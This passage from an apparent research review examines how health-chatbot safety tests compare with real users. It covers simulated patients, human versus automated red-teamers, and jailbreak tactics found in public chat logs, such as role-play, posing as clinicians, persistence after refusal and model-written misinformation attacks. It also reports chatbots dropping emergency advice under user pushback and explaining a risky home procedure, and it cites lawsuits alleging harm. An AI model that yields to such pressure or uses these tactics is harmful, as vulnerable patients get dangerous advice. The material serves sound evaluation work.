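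The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They judged the agent alone responsible for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. With people, the cause was usually something the customer had misunderstood, left vague or only partly done. A developer who worked from the simulated failures could therefore spend too much effort on the agent's own errors and too little on helping it handle these customer problems.

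In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people carry out all 165 airline and retail tasks, each task three times, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They ran the same tasks with 31 different simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models acting as users, up to 77.8% of the time.

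Differences in the transcripts may explain this. People wrote short messages in 29.0% of their turns and were polite in 15.3%, compared with 1.0% and 49.0% for the GPT-4o simulator. Simulators also tended to give names and order numbers all at once, and to try a different approach when things went badly, where a person would complain. The researchers call this an "easy mode" for the agent. They measured some of these habits by matching words, which is approximate, but the differences are large.

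Zhou and colleagues summarised the comparison in an index from 0 to 100 that combines six measures. Four measures concern the user's behaviour, one compares success rates, and one compares the ratings that users gave the agent afterwards. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people.

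Telling simulators to behave more like people has had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona for GPT-5-mini based on the differences they had found, and tested it on 50 tasks. Some habits moved closer to people's, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the success rates moved further from the human ones. Seshadri and colleagues told their simulator to limit politeness, which reduced the gap for some of the groups it had fitted worst.

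Neither team tested a health chatbot, and Zhou and colleagues say that clinical conversations need their own comparison of simulated users with real people. They still recommend testing widely with simulated users, having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and reporting whether the ranking of the systems stays the same.

### Attempts to make simulated patients realistic

Health researchers have mostly checked realism by asking people whether the simulated patient seems real. VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, uses language models to play users who vary in their level of risk and how open they are about it. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, 2026), clinicians from the mental health company Spring Health rated 90 of its conversations. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the simulated users an average of 3.4 for how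 they presented their problems and 2.9 for how they communicated. The clinicians' most common complaint was that the users repeated themselves, and the developers have since changed the simulation to reduce this.

A more serious problem is that the simulated users often didn't behave as instructed. The clinicians' ratings of the user's suicide risk matched the instructions 71.6% of the time, and when they didn't, the clinicians nearly always saw less risk than the developers had intended. Ratings of openness, which had three levels, matched 36.5% of the time, about what random labels would produce. Chatbots have more trouble recognising suicidal thoughts when people hint at them than when people state them. If users whom the test labels as guarded actually speak freely, a good score for that group is weak evidence that the chatbot can recognise risk in guarded people. The clinicians did agree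 well with one another, and with the LLM judge, about how safe the chatbots' replies were. This supports the scoring, but the scores still describe only conversations with these simulated users.

In *SIM-UT*, Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) based their simulated patients on users of three WhatsApp health chatbots: a hearing service in South Africa, a diabetes coach for women in Kenya and a lung screening service in India. Local staff who ran the chatbots compared the personas with samples of earlier conversations and asked for changes until they found the simulations representative. The simulated users mixed languages, misspelled drug names and had practical limits, such as being unable to afford the recommended food. The researchers had to write pushback into the scenarios because simulated users are too cooperative by default.

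That pushback exposed the main failure. The chatbots recognised emergencies, such as bleeding in pregnancy or possible meningitis in a child, and told the user to get help, but they often withdrew the advice when the user played the symptoms down without adding any medical facts. In the first round in Kenya, the chatbot kept to its warning in only 2 of 9 such scenarios. After several rounds of changes, it did so in all of them. Pressing a chatbot for reassurance it should withhold is a jailbreak attempt in the broad sense, so SIM-UT is closer to this report's subject than any of the comparisons with people.

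It also tested complete products, which revealed faults that testing the model alone would have missed. In one conversation, the chatbot raised a concern about high blood pressure after childbirth, but the software around it closed the session when the user politely acknowledged the message. In the early Kenyan rounds, the simulation itself caused a fault because every simulated user wrote from the same WhatsApp contact. The chatbot remembered the previous user and addressed a farmer as a new mother.

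The local staff had the knowledge to judge the personas, but they weren't judging blind, and they kept revising the personas until they were satisfied. Mittal and colleagues don't compare the failures with those in the chatbots' real conversations. Their results show that the chatbots could give way to such pressure, but do not show how often patients apply it or how often it works for them.

In *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026) studied 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot and found wide variation in how people communicate and express emotion. They built a simulator that controls medical content, emotional state, conversational strategy and writing style separately. In a blind test, fifteen people tried to tell its conversations from real ones and were right 55% of the time, compared with 50%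 expected from guessing. They also tested four models on 1,164 cases graded by clinicians. The simulated patient's communication style significantly changed how urgent the models rated a case, an effect that a test with only one articulate patient would miss.

Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, created 44 simulated patients for training clinicians. Participants correctly identified the simulated replies less often than they would have by chance. It is hard to tell whether this is a better result than 55%, because the score covers only the simulated replies. A participant who called every reply real would score zero on them, even if the simulation had fooled nobody.

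### Why looking real is not enough

*From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), which evaluates AI interviewers in psychiatry, treats the simulated patient as part of the measuring instrument because its answers determine what evidence the interviewer can obtain. A simulated patient can seem realistic and still bias the results in a consistent direction.

A simulator can be hard to tell apart from real patients and still badly underestimate how often a chatbot fails. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of patients play down their symptoms after the chatbot has told them to go to hospital. The chatbot withdraws that advice in 60% of those conversations and makes an equally serious mistake in 1% of the others, so its real failure rate is 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 4%. A simulator that copies the other 95% of patients perfectly but never plays down symptoms would show a failure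 rate of 1%, about a quarter of the real rate. Yet even a perfect judge, given equal numbers of real and simulated conversations, could label only 52.5% of them correctly, because the missing 5% are the only clue. This simulator would therefore do better in a blind test than the one that Matos and colleagues built.

A simulator can also imitate people's communication style poorly and still produce success rates close to theirs. In Zhou and colleagues' main results, GPT-4o scored 31.5 out of 100 for communication style, against 87.4 when groups of people were compared with one another. But its success rates were the closest to the human ones, with an average error of 9.6 points, only slightly more than the 8.1 points between groups of people. GPT-5.1 came closest to people in how it reacted when conversations went wrong, but its success rates were the furthest off of the twelve general-purpose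 models listed. A blind test can therefore show that a simulator is crude, but researchers have to compare failures directly to find out whether the simulator's match those of real users.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small assistant with different simulated users, then asked 283 people which assistant they preferred. Training with a model instructed to act as a user made no measurable difference; people preferred that assistant to the untrained one 50.6% of the time. Training with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages raised this to 58.1%. However, UserLM-8B, a simulator fine-tuned in much the same way, scored only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, apparently because it was bad at following the details of a customer's task. A simulator that works well for training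 an assistant can therefore be a bad choice for testing one, and jailbreak tests would need to be validated separately.

### From cooperative users to jailbreak attempts

Most of these studies simulate cooperative users, who want something the chatbot is supposed to provide. Applying their results to jailbreak attempts is an inference, and the error could go in either direction. An overly polite simulated patient may give up sooner than a person who badly wants a dose, which would make the chatbot look safer than it is. But jailbreak testers usually instruct the model playing the user to attack, which may make it more manipulative than nearly any patient and could make the chatbot look less safe than it is.

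Simulated users probably make a chatbot look safer by supplying all the information at once. If they describe their situation fully at the start while real people reveal it gradually, the safeguard's task is easier in the test, as it was when Peart and colleagues put all the signs of distress in one message.

The finding most likely to carry over to health chatbots is that the score depends on who plays the user, as it did with Seshadri and colleagues' simulated customers and Sheoran and Hao's attacking models. Any report of a jailbreak result from one simulated attacker should therefore name the attacker as well as the chatbot.

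### Human and automated attackers

Some researchers have compared people with automated attackers directly, though not on health chatbots. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had professional red-teamers attack four defences, all built on a small Llama 3 model, with 240 harmful requests. Up to three people tried each request, each for up to 30 minutes. On the three defences the team could test fully, people's success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated methods, even though the team counted an automated success if any one of the six worked.

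The red-teamers also broke CYGNET more often than RR, although CYGNET had looked like the stronger defence against automated attacks. Li and colleagues took the automated results for CYGNET from its developers' own paper, which makes this reversal less certain. It is still a reason not to use automated attacks to rank chatbots by how well they will resist people.

The study is now mainly of historical interest. Its automated methods had to succeed within a single turn, whereas about 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one, so the red-teamers may have done better largely because they could hold a conversation. Automated attackers can now do that as well. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) cites work by Kritz and colleagues in which the most capable models attacked as well as experienced people. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025)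 analysed 214,271 attempts at 30 security challenges on a public platform and found that automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Only 5.2% of users automated their attacks, and they may have been more skilled to begin with.

A single figure comparing human and machine attackers is hard to interpret. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that open competitions attract many beginners and people who submit the same thing repeatedly, which lowers the average human success rate, and that a machine may make orders of magnitude more attempts than a person. Beginners' results matter little for defending a system against its most determined attacker, but they may be more relevant than experts' results for forecasting what patients will get out of a health chatbot, because few patients have ever practised an attack.

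### Red-teamers and patients

Few patients have the background of Li and colleagues' red-teamers, who were all native English speakers from the United States or Canada with a university degree. Most of the red-teamers had tested at least three leading language models before their release, and the group chose its tactics from a list that their company had built over dozens of commercial projects.

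Red-teamers with medical knowledge don't necessarily write like patients either. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) brought together 80 clinicians, medical and engineering students, and technical professionals to look for failures in ChatGPT. They ran 376 prompts on four versions, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, and got 1,504 replies. Medically trained reviewers judged 20.1% of the replies inappropriate, and about half of those contained factual errors. In most of the published examples, users introduce themselves as doctors treating a patient, and the tasks include writing medical notes and summarising records. The 20.1% can't serve as an estimate of the failure rate for the public, because the participants were deliberately looking for failures in professional work.

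For 81 of the event's prompts (21.5%), GPT-3.5 gave an appropriate reply and at least one newer version didn't, although GPT-3.5 had the highest overall rate of inappropriate replies. Some of these reversals may be chance, since a model can answer the same prompt differently on another day. Still, a lower overall rate doesn't guarantee that the replies to a particular group of patients have become safer.

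Tests with recruited red-teamers could overestimate or underestimate how often patients would succeed. Red-teamers know more tactics and can invent whatever symptoms or credentials an attack needs, which should make them more successful per attempt. But a patient has a real need for the answer and may keep asking long after a paid tester would have moved on. Patients also vary far more in language, dialect and education than a team of graduates does, and Seshadri and colleagues found that such differences can change how well an AI system performs.

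Researchers could adapt the Oxford trial to make a more suitable comparison. They could give ordinary people a scenario in which they want something the chatbot should withhold, such as a dose when they can't get an appointment, and let them pursue it however they like. Testing simulated patients with the same scenario and chatbot would show whether the two groups choose similar tactics and how often each tactic works for them. Neither Bean and colleagues nor the two customer service teams did this, and the participants in the customer service studies had no safeguard to get past.

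## Jailbreak attempts in public chat logs

Without such a trial, researchers can look at what real users have already typed. Companies keep most conversations private, but several large collections are open to researchers. The way each collection was gathered affects which users and which kinds of jailbreak attempt it includes.

### Where the logs come from

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected just over a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 through a public website. The site gave free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without an account, to anyone who agreed to have their conversations collected and published. The conversations came from about 205,000 internet addresses, 22% of them in the United States, 16% in Russia and 10% in China. Later releases include conversations up to July 2025.

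*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) describes another million conversations, from a website where visitors try out and compare models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats these conversations as evaluation sessions and finds that adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early. People comparing models have a reason to test their limits that patients don't.

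A third kind of log consists of conversations that users chose to publish. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used the Internet Archive to find 142,808 conversations published through share links on ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. They argue that people may behave better than usual when they know researchers are watching, and that using conversations shared afterwards avoids this. But it introduces a different bias, because people publish what they don't mind others reading, and a patient who has talked a chatbot out of sending her to a doctor has little reason to share that conversation.

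In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) read samples from two red-team events at the DEF CON hacker convention and from ShareGPT, a now-closed site that invited users to post their "wildest" ChatGPT conversations. Most of the conversations they read were not jailbreak attempts. People were asking general knowledge questions or finding out what the model could do, perhaps as a warm-up.

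The table shows how often OpenAI's moderation tool flagged users' messages as toxic in four of these collections. The figure for LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a sample of 1,000 conversations.

| Collection | How conversations got in | Conversations | User messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Free access in return for consent | 1,039,785 | 6.05% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Website for trying and comparing models | 1,000,000 | 3.08% |
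| ShareChat | Links that users made public | 142,808 | 2.9% |
| ShareGPT | Conversations that users posted | 94,145 | 0.16% |

WildChat has the highest rate, even though all its users had agreed to publication. Sexual messages made up 89% of the toxic user messages, so free access without an account may have attracted people with requests they would rather not make under their own names. It is hard to be sure of this because the collections differ in several ways. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which uses both WildChat and ShareChat, warns that any comparison between them mixes the effects of collection method, geography and model version.

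### Who is in them and who is missing

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat with about 12,000 randomly sampled users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among people who used each service on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations in WildChat, compared with 3.5% in Copilot, and programming made up 14.5%, compared with 5.1%. Overall, WildChat's users most closely resembled Copilot's heaviest users. A large share of the later WildChat data consists of thousands of prompts built from identical templates rather than conversation, apparently from people using the free service to run software. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat does not represent typical users.

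Copilot isn't a neutral basis for comparison either, since many people used it like a search engine. Still, the mismatch is large and probably matters for jailbreak attempts. People who write fiction with a chatbot every day have more chances to run into its safeguards, and more practice getting around them, than someone who asks about a rash twice a year.

None of these collections comes from a purpose-built health chatbot. They also leave out people unwilling to have their symptoms published, possibly including many with the most sensitive questions.

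### Copied prompts and a few heavy users

Zhao and colleagues found that many of the jailbreak attempts in WildChat were exact copies of texts circulating online. They counted 9,845 uses of the seven most prominent jailbreak prompts, from at most 1,297 internet addresses, or 0.6% of all the addresses in the collection.

The most frequent prompt, whose name refers to erotica, appears 3,903 times but came from only 211 addresses, or about 18 uses per address. A general-purpose role-play prompt appears 2,337 times from 531 addresses. A tester copying the real mix of tactics would therefore weight the erotica prompt most heavily if she counts attempts, but the role-play prompt if she counts people. The chatbot's reply was toxic after 16% of the uses of the role-play prompt, compared with 38% to 71% for the other six prompts. These figures are for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, and a toxic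 reply is a poor sign that a jailbreak succeeded for most health requests.

Role-play was also the leading tactic in the red-teaming challenge analysed in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), where 51% of the adversarial conversations used impersonation or a fictional scenario. Encoding and other ways of disguising the text succeeded least often, in 9.4% of the conversations that used them. This fits the suspicion that tests built around ciphers put effort into a tactic that rarely works, although the participants were contestants with assigned tasks.

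### How varied real attempts are

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) has the largest catalogue of jailbreak tactics from real users. The researchers took single-turn conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt or the reply. They sent each prompt to a small model with light safety training and kept the ones that produced a harmful reply, about 16,850 prompts. They identified 35 tactics by hand in a sample of 200, then had GPT-4 label the rest and propose new tactics when none of the 35 fitted. After merging near-duplicates, they had 5,688 distinct tactics. Some were missing from earlier catalogues, such as putting a disclaimer before the harmful content, hiding it in humour, or blaming the model for not complying.

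The researchers then labelled attacks from three automated methods, PAIR, TAP and PAP, in which a language model words the attack in ordinary prose.

| Source of attacks | Prompts | Distinct tactics | Tactics per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users (WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M) | 16,854 | 5,688 | 6.26 |
| PAIR | 400 | 162 | 4.64 |
| TAP | 398 | 149 | 4.68 |
| PAP | 398 | 118 | 3.93 |

The large difference in distinct tactics is mostly due to sample size, as there are about 42 times as many prompts from real users. A fair comparison would count the distinct tactics in 400 of those prompts, drawn at random. The number of tactics per prompt isn't inflated by sample size in this way, and it was 34% to 59% higher in real attempts than in automated ones.

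Even so, the selection favours elaborate attempts. The sample excludes plain requests that the small model refused, however common such requests are. The researchers also used only single-turn conversations, so the largest catalogue of real users' attempts contains no examples of people asking again after a refusal. Such persistence worked very well in the laboratory tests.

The catalogue does help testers who want a wider range of attacks. The researchers had a language model combine the users' tactics into new attacks on GPT-4. This method found at least one successful attack for 79.9% of harmful requests, about the same as PAIR (78.6%). The gap widened when they looked for several different successful attacks on the same request. Averaged over targets of one to five attacks within 30 tries, the success rate was 60.1%, compared with 44.9% for PAIR.

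### How complex real attempts are

Creo and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, finding that jailbreak attempts were barely more complex than ordinary conversations. They pooled 2.2 million conversations from WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M, ShareGPT, the two DEF CON events and a crowdsourced collection, and drew a balanced sample of about 104,000. They compared jailbreak attempts with ordinary conversations on twelve measures of complexity, including length, variety of vocabulary, readability and how predictable the text is to a language model.

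Their yardstick was Cliff's delta, which measures how far two groups overlap. Take one message *X* at random from the first group and one message *Y* from the second, and compare them on some measure. Then:

δ = P(*X* > *Y*) − P(*X* < *Y*)

A delta of 0 means that neither group tends to score higher, and 1 or −1 means that every message in one group outscores every message in the other. The mean delta over all 36 comparisons was 0.016. If there are no ties, this means that a message from the first group outscores a message from the second in 50.8% of pairs.

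The mean is less informative than it looks, because positive and negative differences cancel. Successful jailbreaks were longer than ordinary conversations (a delta of 0.20, meaning the jailbreak was longer in about 60% of pairs) but had a less varied vocabulary (−0.18), and these two deltas average to 0.01. The sizes of the individual deltas are better evidence. Of the 36 deltas, 33 were under 0.15 in size, which Creo and colleagues treat as negligible, and none was above 0.20.

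A more serious problem is that they identified jailbreak attempts by toxicity scores alone. They labelled a conversation a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the chatbot's messages scored above 0.5, an unsuccessful one if only the user's did, and normal otherwise. Three invented cases illustrate the problem.

| Conversation | User toxic? | Reply toxic? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient politely asks for a dangerous dose and gets it | No | No | Normal |
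| A user enjoys crude banter that the service allows | Yes | Yes | Successful jailbreak |
| A user swears at the chatbot over a bad recipe and gets an apology | Yes | No | Unsuccessful jailbreak |

Only the first is a jailbreak in the sense that matters for a health chatbot, and it is the only one the rule leaves out. Creo and colleagues say they define a jailbreak by its harmful outcome because intent is hard to measure in logs, which is reasonable. But their rule measures toxic language rather than harm, and it requires the user's language to be toxic too. As a result, the "jailbreak" group contains a lot of swearing and sexual talk, and the "normal" group contains polite attempts. Both errors would tend to make the groups look more alike than real attempts and ordinary chat are. For the same reason, the share of conversations they label as jailbreaks (5%) should not be taken as the rate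 of attempts among the public.

### Many tactics in ordinary prose

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. *WildTeaming at Scale* counts the tactics in real attempts and compares them with automated attacks, while Creo and colleagues measure the text itself and compare it with ordinary chat. A message can combine a fictional setting, a disclaimer and a joke and still use everyday sentences of ordinary length. It would look much like the requests for writing help that make up most of WildChat (62% of a sample of English opening prompts fell into the category that includes creative writing).

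A community can also produce a great variety of attempts without any one person being especially inventive, particularly when people copy prompts from one another. Creo and colleagues measured only the wording of attempts, which is not enough to support their suggestion that human ingenuity limits how sophisticated jailbreaks become. A short, simple message may have taken hours of trial and error to find.

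The most likely interpretation is that real attempts vary widely in approach but are hard to pick out by style. If so, synthetic test attacks should read like ordinary requests. One study comes close to testing whether the attacks researchers write for health chatbots do this.

### Synthetic health attacks and real health messages

In *An Audit and Analysis of LLM-Assisted Health Misinformation Jailbreaks Against LLMs*, Hussain, Zhao and Vincent (2025) had GPT-3.5 write jailbreak attacks. The attacks were meant to make a chatbot falsely claim that COVID-19 vaccines cause mpox, that colloidal silver is safe for babies and pregnant women, or that the pandemic was a hoax. The researchers steered the attacking model by hand until they had 109 attacks that had worked on GPT-3.5. They then ran each attack three times on three models. The attacks produced misinformation in 89% of runs on Llama 3.1-8B,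 86% on GPT-3.5 and 81% on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

These rates are high partly because the researchers selected attacks that had already succeeded. They also told the target to answer in one authoritative paragraph, an instruction that a member of the public would be unlikely to add. Attacks that invoked leaked documents succeeded most often, at 94%. Those that relied on emergencies, fear and personal testimony are probably closest to what a worried patient would write, and they had the lowest success rate, 59%.

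Hussain and colleagues compared 96 of their attacks with 96 messages from real users. They found the messages by searching WildChat for keywords on the same three topics and sampled 32 per topic.

| | Model-written attacks | WildChat health messages |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary diversity | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Average length | 938 | 2,556 |
| Punctuation marks | 10 | 87 |
| Reading difficulty | 10.4 | 10.8 |
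| Typical verbs | agree, confirm, prove, support, verify, imagine | have, use, include, make, help, find, provide |
| Themes | Expert validation, suppressed evidence, political control | Fitness, work, social media, the spread and care of disease |

The attacks and the WildChat messages differ most clearly in their verbs. Those in the attacks are used to press the chatbot to endorse a claim, while those in the WildChat messages are mostly used to ask for help or information. The nouns in the attacks repeatedly refer to citations, primary sources and medical experts, while those in the WildChat messages cover more varied topics, including supply chains, bee pollen and music preferences.

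The vocabulary figures are harder to interpret because vocabulary diversity, measured here as the number of different words divided by the total number of words, nearly always falls as a text gets longer and common words recur. The WildChat messages were almost three times as long, so length alone could account for much of the gap between 0.81 and 0.64. Length may also explain why Creo and colleagues found the reverse, with less varied vocabulary in jailbreaks than in ordinary chat, since their jailbreaks were longer.

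Hussain and colleagues compared synthetic jailbreaks with genuine questions from WildChat, not with real jailbreak attempts. They removed toxic messages from the WildChat sample to exclude jailbreaks and requests for misinformation, because they wanted to know whether a filter could separate attacks from genuine questions. Their results suggest that it could, at least for attacks of this type. But the contrast in verbs and themes would exist even if the synthetic attacks were perfect copies of real ones, because people who want a false claim endorsed write differently from people who want advice.

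The WildChat messages also probably don't represent patients' questions. The sample included any message that mentioned COVID-19, and one of the search keywords for colloidal silver was "alternative medicine". The messages average 2,556 (presumably characters), which is several paragraphs, while user messages in HealthChat-11K, a more carefully filtered collection of health conversations, average 24 tokens, or about 18 words. The synthetic attacks are far too long compared with the HealthChat-11K messages, though they look short in Hussain and colleagues' comparison.

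### Why people try

People's motives affect what they ask for and how long they keep trying. For *Summon a demon and bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, who had attacked language models. Most did it for fun or out of curiosity. Some were worried about what the models might do and wanted to expose the risks, and others hoped for a job or attention on social media. Several described it as a game of getting the model to explain something outrageous, such as how to raise the dead. Most estimated spending between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack.

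None of the interviewees said they wanted to cause harm, but people with worse intentions would be unlikely to say so, and the researchers had set out to study people who share their methods openly. They started with the most active participants in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. The group included researchers and engineers from Microsoft and Google. The interviews are useful for learning where jailbreak prompts come from. One participant thought that perhaps a dozen people on Twitter were inventing most of them. The interviews are much less useful for learning about the hundreds of WildChat users who pasted those prompts in.

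The Korean conversations in RICoTA come from a less expert group, fans of a chatbot that played a female college student. Choi and colleagues list 309 of the conversations as having a testing purpose. In 109 of these, users were testing the chatbot technically, in 70 they were getting it to talk about social issues, and in 59 they were "taming" it, or training it to respond as a sexual or romantic partner. Another 51 involved hate speech or harassment, and 20 were attempts to extract private information. Users chose which conversations to show other fans, so the proportions may reflect what was entertaining to post.

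Hobbyists choose a request because it is forbidden, and a ridiculous answer may please them as much as a correct one. Patients want an answer they can use, so they are likely to ask about ordinary drugs and symptoms and to stop when they get an answer they believe, right or wrong. A test that uses requests from jailbreak communities will therefore tend to miss the topics that matter most to patients, even if its tactics are realistic.

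### Risky questions without an attack

HealthChat-11K is the best public evidence on how people phrase health questions. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) filtered WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M for people seeking health information and kept 11,000 conversations containing 25,000 user messages. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label each message with categories developed with two clinicians.

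In a leading question about treatment, the user names a treatment and asks whether it will work, instead of asking what would. These questions made up about 23% of messages asking for a treatment recommendation, and appeared in about a third of conversations with at least one such message. Two clinicians reviewed 75 leading questions. One judged that 26 asked about an inappropriate treatment and the other 28, but they agreed on only 18. So between 24% (both clinicians) and 48% (at least one) of the leading questions were risky. On the stricter count, risky leading questions made up about one in twenty of all requests for a treatment recommendation.

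Some people asked what dose to take of a supplement or herb that was not an accepted treatment for anything. One parent wanted to carry out a medical procedure on their child at home. The chatbot replied that only a professional should do it, and then explained how. In the Duke University article *The hidden risks of asking AI for health advice*, Spivey comments that a doctor would have ended the conversation instead.

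The parent used no disguise, fictional frame or pressure to get an answer that a safeguard should have withheld. A benchmark of jailbreak tactics would have no category for this. Creo and colleagues' rule would presumably label it normal, and *WildTeaming at Scale* would have dropped it unless the moderation tool had flagged it. To reproduce such cases, a tester would need simulated patients who already believe in a bad treatment and take it for granted in their questions. MedPRESS starts from a similar idea, but its patients go on to demand agreement, an escalation that the leading questions in HealthChat-11K often don't need.

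Some users do appear to pose as clinicians to get franker advice, a tactic Paruchuri and colleagues mention. This supports including false claims of authority in synthetic tests. They give no count of these users, and counting them would be difficult because the text alone rarely shows whether someone is a nurse, a student, or a patient pretending to be either.

HealthChat-11K also shows some users persisting after they disagree with the chatbot, though only about 2% of conversations contain any disagreement or negative reaction from the user. After a user disagrees, the conversation is almost as likely to continue with another disagreement as to end. Paruchuri and colleagues suggest that these users may be trying to correct a mistake or to keep pressing the chatbot until it agrees.

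That 2% is probably too low for a health chatbot today. Paruchuri and colleagues removed toxic conversations, which may have excluded angry users and, because moderation tools also flag self-harm, some people in crisis. How often users push back against refusals also depends on how often the chatbot refuses, so the mix of tactics in GPT-3.5 logs may not match what users try on a newer model that refuses different things.

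## Long conversations in case records and in tests

Most conversations in the public logs are too short to show a user persisting over several turns. According to Zhao and colleagues, about 59% of WildChat's conversations have a single turn, and the average is about 2.5 turns. Only 3.7% go beyond ten turns. Each of those has at least eleven, so together they contain at least 16% of all the turns in the collection. Long conversations therefore matter more for a failure rate per message than for a failure rate per conversation.

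WildChat over-represents heavy users, but Bing Copilot conversations were not longer than WildChat's. In a random sample of 175,061 Copilot conversations from 2024, Hicke and Tomlinson counted about 4.6 messages per conversation, or 2.3 turns. Both sets of figures are old. User messages per Copilot conversation rose about 1.5-fold in the six months Hicke and Tomlinson studied, so conversations may be longer now, although the number in WildChat fell slightly.

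Health tests with three, four, nine or eleven turns are therefore longer than a typical conversation. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026), a viewpoint article in JMIR Mental Health, reports that newer multi-turn tests tend to use five turns. It also lists tests of 10 and 12 turns, an Anthropic test of about 15 and an OpenAI test of 40.

Some real conversations are far longer than any of these. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues collected the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. They counted messages, so the table halves their figures to approximate the number of turns.

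| Conversations | Length in turns |
|---|---|
| Jamil and Schmitt's test | 3 |
| Sheoran and Hao's test | 4 |
| Schoene and Canca's scripts | 9 and 11 |
| Peart and colleagues' test | 21 |
| OpenAI's long-conversation test (October 2025) | 40 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | average 2.0 |
| Bing Copilot (2024) | average 2.3 |
| WildChat (2023–24) | average 2.5 |
| ShareGPT | average 3.5 |
| Users who reported harm | median 7, average 41, longest about 2,500 |

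Even among people who reported harm, half of the conversations had about seven turns or fewer, a length that existing tests can cover. But ten of the 19 people had at least one conversation of more than 1,000 messages. One person exchanged 121,415 messages in 984 conversations over 583 days. The longest conversation contained only about 1% of those messages, so a test of one very long conversation would miss most of that person's history with the chatbot.

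### Lawsuits after months of use

In the best-known court case, Raine v. OpenAI, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in August 2025 over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him and drew him away from the people who supported him (Los Angeles Times, 2025). According to the complaint, as described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, Adam first used ChatGPT for homework, then began to talk about his life, and the chatbot gradually became his "confidant and therapist". The complaint also alleges that OpenAI could identify and stop dangerous conversations but never stopped Adam's.

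OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company told the court the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT. The company also argues that he repeatedly bypassed its safeguards during about nine months of use, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide* (2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that need more context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and later noted that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

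These are claims by two opposing parties, not court findings. They are less contradictory than they look, because a chatbot can refer someone to help more than 100 times in nine months and still give dangerous answers in between.

The parties disagree more directly about whether the case involved jailbreaks. OpenAI says the user bypassed the safeguards, while the family says the safeguards failed as the relationship deepened. An attacking model could reproduce the first kind of failure in a test, but reproducing the second requires a long and mostly ordinary conversation.

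In one week of October 2026, eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs filed more complaints against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The state suits share outside counsel and large identical passages, so they shouldn't count as eight independent pieces of evidence.

Some of the private suits allege failures that did not require the user to try to defeat a safeguard. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a suit in which a woman's parents allege that the chatbot designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. The claim that this contributed to her death is untested in court, as EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*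 reports a suit in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

### Chat logs from people who reported harm

Lawsuits give the public only the excerpts each side chooses to quote. The 19 logs Moore and colleagues studied are much fuller, with 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The participants came through a survey, a support organisation and referrals from journalists. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced as ChatGPT's default.

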